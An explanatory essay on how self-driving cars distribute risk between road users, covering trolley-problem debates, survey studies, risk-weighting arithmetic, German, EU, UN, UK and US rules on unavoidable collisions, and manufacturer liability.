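Cars that follow no harm rule still affect who gets hurt, even if their maker is right that choices between victims may be too rare to matter. On every trip, a car's software controls how much room it gives a cyclist, how closely it follows the vehicle ahead and how fast it passes a parked van, and each of these settings moves a little risk from one person to another. Some philosophers also think designers can learn what matters from a case that no car ever meets.

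### A million passes

Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist on a two-way road and has 2.4 m of free space to divide between the cyclist and the oncoming traffic. The figures below are invented and are per million passes. They assume that every extra 30 cm halves the chance of a collision on that side, half of all collisions with cyclists cause a serious injury, and a collision with an oncoming vehicle seriously injures 0.2 people on average.

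| Gap to cyclist | Gap to oncoming traffic | Cyclists hit | Oncoming vehicles hit | Serious injuries to cyclists | Serious injuries in vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 1.5 m | 8 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 m | 0.9 m | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 m | 0.6 m | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

No single pass is a dilemma. Even when the car leaves the cyclist only 0.9 m, it hits someone in just 9 of every million passes. But a company that chooses 0.9 m instead of 1.5 m should expect three more seriously injured cyclists per million passes, and 0.6 fewer seriously injured people in vehicles. If Waymo's cars met this situation once every 100 miles, they would have met it about 2.7 million times by the end of June 2026, and the smaller gap would have meant about eight more seriously injured cyclists.

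Telling the car to avoid collisions doesn't settle how wide a gap to leave between it and a cyclist. Gaps of 1.2 m and 1.5 m both lead to six collisions, but the wider gap halves the injuries to cyclists and doubles the injuries in vehicles. A car that protected only its own passengers would leave the cyclist 0.9 m, because hitting a cyclist hardly endangers anyone inside.

Human drivers make the same trade-off, but their habits vary from person to person. Every car in a fleet uses the same setting, and someone at the company chose that setting or the training data it came from.

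In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call a car that only tries to avoid crashes an "implicit" ethical agent. Its actions have ethical effects, but it can't weigh one kind of harm against another, so they think it would be "dumbfounded" if every path led to casualties. This overstates the problem for a braking-first car, which would still brake in that situation.

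Krügel and Uhl (2022) describe a statistical version of the dilemma that is harder to avoid. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, they explain that when a situation occurs a million times, some accidents are unavoidable. The company doesn't know who the victims will be, but it can estimate how many will be cyclists.

Unlike in a trolley case, however, the car can reduce the total risk. If it waited behind the cyclist until the oncoming lane was clear, it would endanger hardly anyone.

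### Goodall's case for managing risk

Noah Goodall thinks risk management is a better model for these decisions than the trolley problem. The car would weight the severity of each outcome by its probability, as in Goodall's case of the bus on the bridge, and could count delay in the same sum as injury.

Goodall cites values that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015: $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time. If waiting behind the cyclist takes ten seconds and each car carries one passenger, a million waits add up to about 2,800 hours, worth $37,000. A million passes with a gap of 1.5 m would cause 1.8 serious injuries. If a serious injury counts a tenth as much as a death, those injuries cost about $1.7 million, so the car should wait. A long queue behind the car would narrow the difference, as would any crashes caused by waiting.

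Goodall likes the method partly because investigators could trace a car's calculations after a crash and engineers could then adjust the values. It also always recommends an action and takes into account how likely each outcome is. A car that follows a strict ranking of things to avoid might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even when braking would lead to only a mild collision.

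Goodall acknowledges problems with the method. In one example, from a Google patent on positioning a car within its lane, a car travelling between a large truck and a small car would move towards the small car, since a crash with the truck would be worse. Over millions of miles, this shifts risk from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars without anyone's consent. Similarly, a car that kept a longer distance behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in a crash would hit small, cheap cars more often, and their owners may be poorer.

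Minimising total risk therefore does not ensure that the result is fair. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that it is unfair to program cars to systematically prioritise their occupants over people in other vehicles, even though most consumers would prefer to buy such cars.

It isn't clear how far companies already make such calculations. Krügel (2024), in a dissertation also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describes several Google and Waymo patents in which a car compares manoeuvres by expected cost, including the risks to other road users. These patents show that engineers considered the idea, but not that any car uses it.

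### What people chose in surveys

Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl have tested whether the public would be content with a car that only tries to avoid collisions. Krügel thinks ethicists and engineers have been talking past each other. Ethicists usually take the crash as given and argue about who gets hurt, while engineers try to make crashes less likely and refer to other vehicles as "obstacles". Their surveys asked people to weigh the probability of a crash together with its severity.

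The first set had 1,011 American participants, each of whom judged one case. In the standard trolley case, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% would still divert it. The share fell gradually as the chance of escape rose, reaching 49% at an 80% chance.

At that point the expected number of deaths is one on either track (5 × 0.2 = 1), so an even split is roughly what we would expect from people who count expected deaths. But if everyone had reasoned this way, the share would have stayed high until then, whereas it began to fall earlier.

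Krügel and Uhl then replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car approaching a narrow stretch of road, with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of hitting the single worker was 1%, and the chance of hitting the five ranged from 1% down to 0.2%. The answers were almost the same as in the trolley cases, so about half of participants would still endanger the single worker when a collision with the five was only a fifth as likely. A car that only tried to avoid collisions would then have driven on the side of the five.

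The German survey was closer to ordinary driving. Each participant saw a yellow self-driving car between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 steps. The other road users were cars carrying one to five people or, in some cases, a cyclist on the right. The closer the yellow car came to one of them, the more likely it was to hit them, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision. The 1,807 participants each judged one of 29 situations.

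On average, people moved the yellow car towards the vehicle with fewer occupants. Those who imagined themselves inside the yellow car gave much the same answers, although leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. To check that participants had understood this, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 people to find the safest position for themselves, and the average answer was the exact middle. Another 57 people were asked to pick the correct picture, and 50 did.

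In Krügel and Uhl's regression, the yellow car moved only about two of the 99 steps for each extra passenger, or 8 or 9 steps when one neighbour carried five people instead of one. In three of the eight unbalanced situations with the participant aboard, the average position didn't differ significantly from the middle. The cyclist got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the evidence for this was weak when each side had one person.

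Krügel's description of the sample as representative is doubtful, because only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants answered two questions about the task correctly and could finish it. The excluded majority might have answered differently. When the yellow car was empty, people who solved a well-known arithmetic trick question gave more weight to the number of passengers, so excluding people who failed the questions about the task may have increased the weight given to that number in the results.

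### What stated preferences can settle

These results seem to conflict with *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff. Across six online studies, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives and wanted others to buy them, but for themselves they preferred a car that protected its passengers at all costs.

Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they face a risk of harm rather than certain harm, as someone might enter a burning building for a child if they had a chance of surviving. This is plausible, but the studies also asked different questions. Bonnefon and colleagues asked which car people would want to ride in, while Krügel and Uhl asked where a car should drive. Participants in both projects lost nothing by being generous. A better test would have them lose real money whenever "their" car crashed.

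Stated preferences can show that a policy conflicts with public expectations. The German results are fair evidence that many people want a car's decisions to depend on how many people it endangers, as well as how likely it is to hit something. Public expectations matter in practice because people can refuse to use the cars. Awad and colleagues, quoted in Nyholm's (2023) *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, warn that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, "their work would be useless if citizens were to disagree".

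Surveys can't show that a preference is right, since a majority could favour a racist rule. They also record people's choices but not their reasons, and most respondents had little experience of self-driving cars. The philosopher John Harris, whose objections Nyholm describes, wants society to settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation instead of reactions to cartoons. Surveys don't reliably predict public reactions either. Bonnefon and colleagues' results might have led Mercedes-Benz to expect approval for putting the people in the car first, but according to Nyholm, Christoph von Hugo's remark caused an outcry.

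Krügel and Uhl suggest training cars on the judgments of a representative sample to find a consensus. But averaging people's judgments about where a car should drive in its lane is a poor substitute for consent, because cyclists may be a minority of the sample and bear most of the risk.

### Can a case matter if it never happens?

The philosopher Geoff Keeling defends the use of trolley cases against four objections, including the objection that cars will never face such cases. Himmelreich doubts that a car could be in such a case and still have enough control to choose. Davnall argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response, so the car would have no choice to make.

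Allen Wood makes a more basic complaint about trolley cases in general. He thinks the only real moral question they raise is how anyone let the situation arise. Nyholm recounts that Wood approved of the novelist Dorothy Allison's answer to a similar puzzle, in which a single lifeboat can reach either five people or one. Allison refused to choose and asked why there weren't more lifeboats. Andrew Chatham similarly advised preventing the mistake that leads to such a choice.

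Keeling grants for the sake of argument that cars will never meet these cases, but replies that the cases would still be relevant. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles have no size and lose no energy when they collide. No real gas meets these conditions, but the law still describes many real gases well. An invented case can likewise isolate one feature of an action and help us judge whether that feature matters morally.

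Keeling uses the case of the skidding motorcyclist to test the view that only total harm matters. On that view, the car must accelerate into the motorcyclist if this kills one person and saves a crowd. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake instead, because requiring it to kill the motorcyclist would demand too much. If so, something besides total harm matters, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

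This is a good argument against anyone who would minimise harm in every case. But Keeling directs it at De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who called avoiding harm the "main" safety goal and didn't say it was the only thing that mattered. A defender of minimising harm could also agree that the car should brake, arguing that cars which rammed people whenever they predicted a worse crash would often be wrong and do more harm overall.

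The comparison with physics also has a weakness. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a judgment about an invented crash would hold in a real one.

The difference between killing and letting die doesn't help a braking-first designer when the car itself is the danger, though the designer may welcome the motorcyclist case because their car would brake. In Philippa Foot's original trolley case, the decision falls to the driver, who will kill five people by staying on course or one by steering. Foot saw this as a conflict between two duties not to kill, and thought the driver could steer towards the one. A self-driving car that brakes in its lane and hits five people has killed them, so its maker can't say it merely let them die.

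### Do certain outcomes teach anything about risk?

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, give the best-known statement of the objection that trolley cases differ morally from real crashes. They point to three differences:

- Groups of people program cars in advance and can consider anything relevant, while one person at the switch decides on the spot with only a few facts.
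- Real crashes raise questions of moral and legal responsibility, which trolley cases set aside.
- The outcomes in trolley cases are certain, while those of real crashes are not.

They consider the last difference "categorical". In their case of the oncoming truck, many people would refuse to have the car swerve if that were certain to kill the pedestrian. But if swerving had only a 1% chance of killing the pedestrian, many would think it right to do so to save the five passengers.

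In response to the complaint about missing facts, Keeling accepts that real crashes involve responsibility, but argues that if it matters whether a car kills someone or lets them die, it still matters when other factors do too. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, add that a thought experiment could include the missing facts, for example by specifying who would be liable or using a switch that works only 80% of the time.

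For the complaint about risk, Keeling uses the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. The car doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in. It gives each world ωᵢ a probability cr(ωᵢ), and an action leads to an outcome xᵢ in that world, with a moral value u(xᵢ). The best-known rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ)·u(xᵢ)

Keeling argues that trolley cases help only with assigning values to outcomes. Risk adds the problem of how to combine those values, but designers need the values with or without risk.

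This can explain the 1% example. Suppose all five passengers will die unless the car swerves, and swerving has a probability p of killing the pedestrian. If killing the pedestrian is k times as bad as letting one passenger die, the car should swerve when kp is less than 5. For someone who sets k at 10, swerving is wrong if the pedestrian is certain to die but right if the chance is below 50%. Anyone who sets k between 5 and 500 would reject swerving if the pedestrian's death is certain and accept it if the chance is 1%. The two judgments can therefore come from one set of values, and a trolley case could help to identify those values.

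Keeling's reply would be weaker if the value of a life depended on how likely death was. Goodall proposes something like this. A life would count for much more when death is nearly certain, because people will spend far more to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the same number of deaths through ordinary safety measures. Trolley cases, in which death is certain, would then lead us to give small risks too much weight.

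Krügel and Uhl's American results count somewhat against this. Participants answered almost identically whether the single person faced certain death or a 1% risk, with the chances for the five reduced in the same proportion. This suggests that people's judgments about outcomes that are certain carry over fairly well to small risks, at least in simple cases.

Trolley cases still don't address what is wrong with exposing someone to a danger that never harms them, a question that ordinary driving raises constantly. Passing a cyclist with 20 cm to spare is wrong even if the cyclist is unhurt. Keeling defines an outcome broadly enough to include the fact that the car took this risk, but a case without risk can't show how bad taking it was. Keeling therefore shows that trolley cases are relevant, but Nyholm and Smids are right that a designer needs much more.

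Nyholm later takes a similar position, using trolley cases as one method among several. Nyholm thinks they are useful at least indirectly, because working out how they differ from real crashes shows what matters in real crashes. Almost any comparison would meet that low standard. The chapter is more useful on who caused the danger. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both argue that a person who drove recklessly may fairly bear more of the risk, whereas everyone in a standard trolley case is equally innocent.

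### Can a car reason this way?

Another objection is that a verdict on a trolley case is a rule, and modern driving software mostly isn't a set of rules. Himmelreich worries about a mismatch between ethicists, who write principles from the top down, and engineers, who train neural networks from the bottom up.

Basl and Behrends develop this into a stronger argument. They imagine two programmers who disagree about how much of a car's training should consist of unavoidable crashes. One wants the car to do the right thing in these crashes, however rare they are. The other fears that training for them would make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even lead it into more crashes. If the second programmer is right and both want to save as many lives as possible, they should leave unavoidable crashes out of the training, even if the car sometimes kills five people where it could have killed one.

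To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a car causes five deaths per billion miles in ordinary driving and, once every ten billion miles, faces a choice between five victims and one. Perfect behaviour in those cases would save four lives each time, or 0.4 per billion miles. If the extra training made ordinary driving 8% more deadly, the added deaths would cancel that benefit.

Experiments can test whether training involves this trade-off. When Theodoridis and colleagues gave a driving model brief extra training on sudden hazards, it learned to brake hard with little effect on its ordinary driving. But teaching a car to brake is much simpler than teaching it to choose between victims, so the second programmer could still be right about the harder task.

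Keeling concedes that the objection is "decisive" against one use of trolley cases, turning the verdicts about them into an algorithm for crashes. One such algorithm, from the philosopher Derek Leben, compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Keeling doubts that a car could know those chances, or even how many people were involved.

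A principle can explain what makes an action right even if nobody uses it to decide what to do. A utilitarian may think that the best action is the one that produces the most welfare, and also that people do better when they act from gratitude or kindness than when they calculate. Designers could likewise use trolley cases to work out what matters, and then build a car that never applies a rule for choosing between victims.

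This reply works, and it fits Basl and Behrends's conclusion. Their imagined programmers use the principle of saving the most lives, but apply it to the whole range of situations their car will meet. Keeling may even concede too much about engineering, because the Munich planner compares risks with an explicit formula, although only in simulation.

### Is the question political?

Himmelreich also objects that people disagree about morality, so no answer that rests on a moral theory will win broad acceptance. He wants a political compromise between people who will go on disagreeing. In a popular article, he adds that everyday features of traffic, such as crosswalks, raise the hard questions, and that these concern everyone in a city. He writes that "extreme situations are a distraction".

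Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the result but denies that acceptance is enough. A rule can be immoral even if a society agrees on it. People also accept laws, such as those against theft and murder, that rest partly on moral arguments. And if the question were purely one of social choice in the economists' sense, people's preferences alone would determine the answer, however bad it was.

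Keeling is right that a political process needs moral arguments. But his comparison with criminal law is not very reassuring, because nearly everyone already agrees that murder is wrong, while people disagree about how much extra risk a passenger should take for a cyclist. The technical point may not apply either. Nyholm notes that Himmelreich uses "social choice" loosely to mean public deliberation of the kind John Rawls described, in which people with different moral views look for terms they can all accept. Trolley cases could contribute arguments to that deliberation, but they can't determine who should make the final decision.

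### What a braking-first designer still has to decide

Nyholm and Smids think that leaving a car without a set response to cases like the oncoming truck would be an unacceptable omission. A braking-first car has one, and the public can know it in advance. Its designer must be willing to defend braking towards five people even if only one person is standing to the side.

The designer also has to choose settings for ordinary driving: how much room to leave a cyclist, when to wait instead of overtaking, how closely to follow, and how hard to brake for an uncertain detection when a motorcycle is close behind. All of these depend on how much an injury to a passenger counts compared with an injury to someone outside.

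When a company chooses how much room its cars leave cyclists, it implicitly weighs injuries to cyclists against injuries to people in vehicles, even if it has never discussed the question. In the invented example of the million passes, a gap of 1.5 m is the best of the four in the table if all serious injuries count equally. A gap of 0.9 m is best only if an injury in a vehicle counts more than ten times as much as an injury to a cyclist. A company could do the same calculation with real data for its own cars and decide whether it would be willing to defend the result.

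Someone must also decide what the car should do after a collision, as the San Francisco dragging showed. Another survey of 1,138 Americans, reported by Krügel, found a strong preference for cars that would stop, call the police and record what had happened. Many participants said they would pay for the technology.

If a car never steers at one person to spare another, its designer can leave much of the trolley debate open, including whether a child's life counts for more than an adult's and whether killing one person to save five is ever right. The designer would have to answer the second question if they allowed the car to swerve into occupied space on fast roads, where braking helps least.

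## What laws and standards require in an unavoidable collision

German and EU law prohibit self-driving cars from choosing between people based on age or any other personal characteristic. Neither settles whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting three. Rules elsewhere mostly require cars to avoid collisions, or to drive at least as safely as a careful human, and leave choices between victims to the manufacturer.

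### The German Ethics Commission

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of 14 under a former constitutional court judge. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its 20 rules aren't binding, but they influenced the law that Germany passed four years later. Several of them concern emergencies:

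- Designers should keep dilemmas from arising in the first place, partly by making cars drive defensively.
- A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- A car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may "offset victims against one another", although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
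- People who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission knew that putting people before property could backfire, for example if hitting a road tanker caused an oil spill or other damage cut off a city's electricity. It kept the rule because cars can follow it with existing technology and it should reduce harm in most cases.

The commission's position on numbers is harder to follow. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have treated the passengers merely as a means of saving others. The commission thought a car's programming could be different, since nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk in advance. Christoph Lütge, one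 of its members, drew the same distinction in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, noting that the people on the plane are real and identifiable.

This argument works only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Suppose a car has to hit either a group of three or a fourth person standing alone, and each of the four is equally likely to be in any position. Each person has a 75% chance of being hit if the car always hits the group, but only a 25% chance if it always hits the lone person, so the second policy benefits everyone equally. But for someone who always walks alone, the second policy only increases the risk. A policy of saving the larger number therefore meets the condition only roughly, at best.

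The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It left open cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible. Choosing the fewest deaths seemed reasonable to the commission in those cases, but its members couldn't fully agree and recommended further study. For example, a car whose brakes have failed might have one person on the left of its lane and three on the right. Steering onto the pavement at someone who was safe until then is much harder to justify.

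### German and EU law

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person's life or another's, the system must not weigh the lives further by personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

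Parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims, its sentence about reducing injuries and its protection for uninvolved people. The number of people in a car's path isn't a personal characteristic of any of them, so the Act's wording neither permits nor forbids counting them. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. This gap doesn't make counting lawful, because the constitution's protection of human dignity, which the court relied on in the hijacking case, still applies.

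A braking-first car would brake towards a person rather than swerve into a rubbish bin. German law puts people before property, so it seems to require the car to hit the bin, provided the car can tell the two apart with enough confidence.

Germany still allows driverless cars only in areas that the authorities have individually approved, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

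EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to document that a system is free of "unreasonable safety risks" to people inside and outside the vehicle. Annex II requires the system to brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and to minimise risk. When a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". It also must not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside, which rules out the occupants-first policy that Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes-Benz described. Like the German Act, the regulation has no rule about the number of people at risk.

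Under Annex II, the system should also take road users' vulnerability into account. A planner can therefore treat pedestrians as more fragile than people in cars, but whether it can use age is less clear. A planner that chose between two people using age-based injury predictions would probably break the ban, even if its designers valued all lives equally. Braking earlier for children would not break it, since the ban covers only unavoidable risks to life.

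*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change Annex II. It kept the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle, but began to lift it for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything cutting in, crossing or already in their path. The tests include moving objects hidden from view. A manufacturer can meet this requirement only by keeping the car's speed low enough, which is feasible in a car park but not on ordinary streets.

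### Rules about avoiding the collision

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car on motorways while a human stays ready to take over. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another one. In an emergency it may brake as hard as it can and steer, although the original version of the regulation, in force since 2021, did not let it cross the lane markings. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision when the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

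v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the time a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a latency of 0.35 seconds. For a vehicle travelling 36 km/h slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 m. In situations that the regulation doesn't specify, the system must reduce the risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

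The Council of the EU lists Regulation 157 among the many UN regulations up for amendment in June 2026. The regulation now matters less in practice because Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they were dropping the kind of system it covers. The German parliament's researchers attribute these decisions to high costs and low demand.

The newer UN Regulation 185 covers driverless vehicles on all kinds of roads. A UN forum adopted it on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that their system poses no unreasonable risk. According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the approach relies more on this case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch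 than on pass/fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft's performance requirements as general and qualitative. Such requirements leave each manufacturer to decide and justify what its car does when it can't avoid hitting someone.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent governments formal notice of it on July 30, and governments normally have six months to object, so the objection period would run until the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving had expected the regulation to take effect about a month after its adoption. The official guidance on interpreting the regulation is also still a draft, with a vote due in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

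The United States has no federal rule about choosing between victims. In its first policy on automated vehicles, published in 2016, NHTSA asked companies to address how their cars resolve ethical conflicts, such as those between the safety of occupants and that of other people. The agency dropped this request when it replaced the policy a year later.

The US emergency braking standard, FMVSS 127, covers only braking. The 2024 rule requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. In one test, a child runs out from behind parked vehicles. Others check that the car doesn't brake hard unnecessarily, for example when it drives over a steel plate. No test includes a second person whom the car could hit instead. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, and a carmakers' association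 sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule.

Robotaxi companies certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, none of which yet covers how an automated driving system should drive. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through recalls and investigations like the one in Santa Monica. This may change. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that the agency announced in July that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The US has also supported the UN's work and said in January that it would publish the global version of the draft rules for public comment.

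### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". As of 2025, the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

This standard is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, so Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't by itself show that its cars would meet it. The standard also covers driving before an emergency. Waymo compares its cars with a model of an attentive human who approaches at the same speed, which tests only part of what the standard requires.

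English law makes some allowance for drivers in an emergency. In a 1988 appeal from Hong Kong, the Privy Council considered the case of a coach driver who had braked and swerved when a car cut in. The coach skidded across the central reservation and hit an oncoming bus, killing a passenger. The judges found the driver not negligent, because a careful driver might have reacted the same way in that instant.

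The allowance in this case exists because people have no time to think in an emergency, whereas a manufacturer writes its car's response months in advance. That difference weakens the argument a manufacturer could make from the case, that its car shouldn't have to find the best possible manoeuvre in half a second. It would be reasonable to excuse a manufacturer for its sensors' uncertainty about who was in the way, but not for choosing a bad rule.

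The Act's standard also concerns overall safety, so a car that handled one rare emergency worse than a careful driver could still meet it by preventing many ordinary crashes. The standard doesn't determine whether a careful driver would steer at one person to spare three. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murdering a cabin boy for food, and English courts have since been reluctant to accept saving more lives as a defence for killing someone. A company would therefore have little legal authority for defending a death on the grounds that its car saved more people.

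The UN's similar standard leaves even more to manufacturers. The draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Companies explain how they define and apply it, and no method counts as better than another. This flexibility helps when comparing very different vehicles, but it also lets a company choose a comparison that suits its car.

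### One emergency, three designs

In an example based on one by the German legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus*, a car has three pedestrians over 65 in its lane and a child on the pavement. Braking in lane gives each of the three a 40% chance of injury, while turning onto the pavement gives the child an 85% chance.

A car that always brakes stays in its lane. A car that minimises expected injuries turns onto the pavement, because braking would cause 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 expected injuries and turning would cause 0.85. It would brake only if the risk to each of the three people were below about 28%. A third car counts an injury to someone over 65 as half an injury, which lowers the total for braking to 0.6, so it brakes.

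| Rules | Always brake | Minimise expected injuries | Weight injuries by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission (advisory) | Permitted | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| German law of 2021 | Permitted | Not addressed; constitutional doubts | Forbidden |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Permitted | Not addressed | Forbidden |
| UN Regulation 157 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
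| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Manufacturer must justify it | Manufacturer must justify it | Manufacturer must justify it |
| British Act of 2024 | Probably permitted | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| US federal standards | Permitted | Not addressed | Not addressed |

UN Regulation 157 doesn't apply because it covers only roads closed to pedestrians. The Ethics Commission's rules probably forbid turning onto the pavement because the child there has nothing to do with the danger until the car steers at them. If all four people had been in the car's path from the start, this would be the kind of case on which the commission couldn't agree.

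The rules allow a car to simply brake in its lane here only because every alternative endangers someone. If the pavement were empty and the car could reach it safely, the EU's requirement to avoid foreseeable collisions would count against staying in lane. A braking-first car would steer into the clear space, so it fits the European rules better than a car that can only brake in a straight line.

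In this crash, the car that weights injuries by age does the same thing as the always-brake car, although German and EU law forbid such weighting. An investigator who looked only at this crash couldn't tell the two cars apart. With the ages reversed, the weighted car would compare 1.2 with about 0.43 and turn onto the pavement. A regulator would therefore have to inspect the software or repeat the test with different mannequins, which would work only if the car could recognise their ages.

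### Liability for a written rule

In some countries, an injured pedestrian's compensation hardly depends on the car's design. Germany holds a vehicle's keeper liable even without fault, and its parliament's researchers think this keeps victims fully protected. They write that it is still unclear how insurers and manufacturers should divide the cost. In Britain, the insurer pays for an accident that a self-driving car causes and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A written rule matters more when the insurer tries to recover that money, and in the United States, where the victim may have to prove negligence or a defect.

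A company that writes down a trade-off creates evidence that its opponents can use in court. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned in a fuel-tank fire. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion. The victims' lawyers used a 1973 memo by a GM engineer, who had multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 and divided the result by 41 million cars to get about $2.40 per car. In experiments by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish companies for analysing the costs and benefits of safety, even though regulators routinely do such analyses.

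The child on the pavement would have a particularly strong case against the company whose car minimises expected injuries, because the company's own rule would show that it had planned to steer at someone in the child's position. The three people in the lane would have a weaker case against a company whose car braked, because any design that spared them would have hit the child. A lawyer could still argue that the braking car was going too fast or failed to use a clear lane.

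The Ethics Commission suggested that manufacturers should face no special liability if they do everything that can reasonably be expected to make their systems safe. It compared automated driving to airbags, where a death caused by improper inflation is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it took all reasonable steps to minimise the risk. The comparison works well for a car that brakes but fails to stop in time. It is less convincing for a car that steers at a bystander, because that car is doing what its designers intended, whereas the airbag malfunctioned.

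Liability risk gives companies a reason not to write rules down, but an unstated trade-off, such as the one implied by an ordinary lane-keeping penalty, can also injure people. If nobody at the company calls it an ethical rule, regulators and the public may never ask about it. Treating written rules more harshly than unstated ones would then reward companies for not examining what their cars do.

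Newer laws reduce this advantage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. Britain's Act will make it a crime for authorised companies to withhold certain safety information or give false information. Draft UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require companies to find the root cause of any collision during testing and to show before approval that they had fixed any problem in their system that contributed to it.

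Tsipursky argues that regulators need evidence of what a robotaxi does in situations ordinary rules don't cover, and a plain-language account for the public, but not every line of code. A company with a braking-first design could provide both without putting a value on anyone's life. It would only have to state how certain the car must be that a space is clear and what objects it will hit to avoid a person.

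Under the EU directive, a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect caused by complying with legal requirements. If a law required cars to save the larger number of people, a company could use that defence when the child's family sued. None of the rules in the table requires this, so a company that programs its cars this way takes the legal risk itself.
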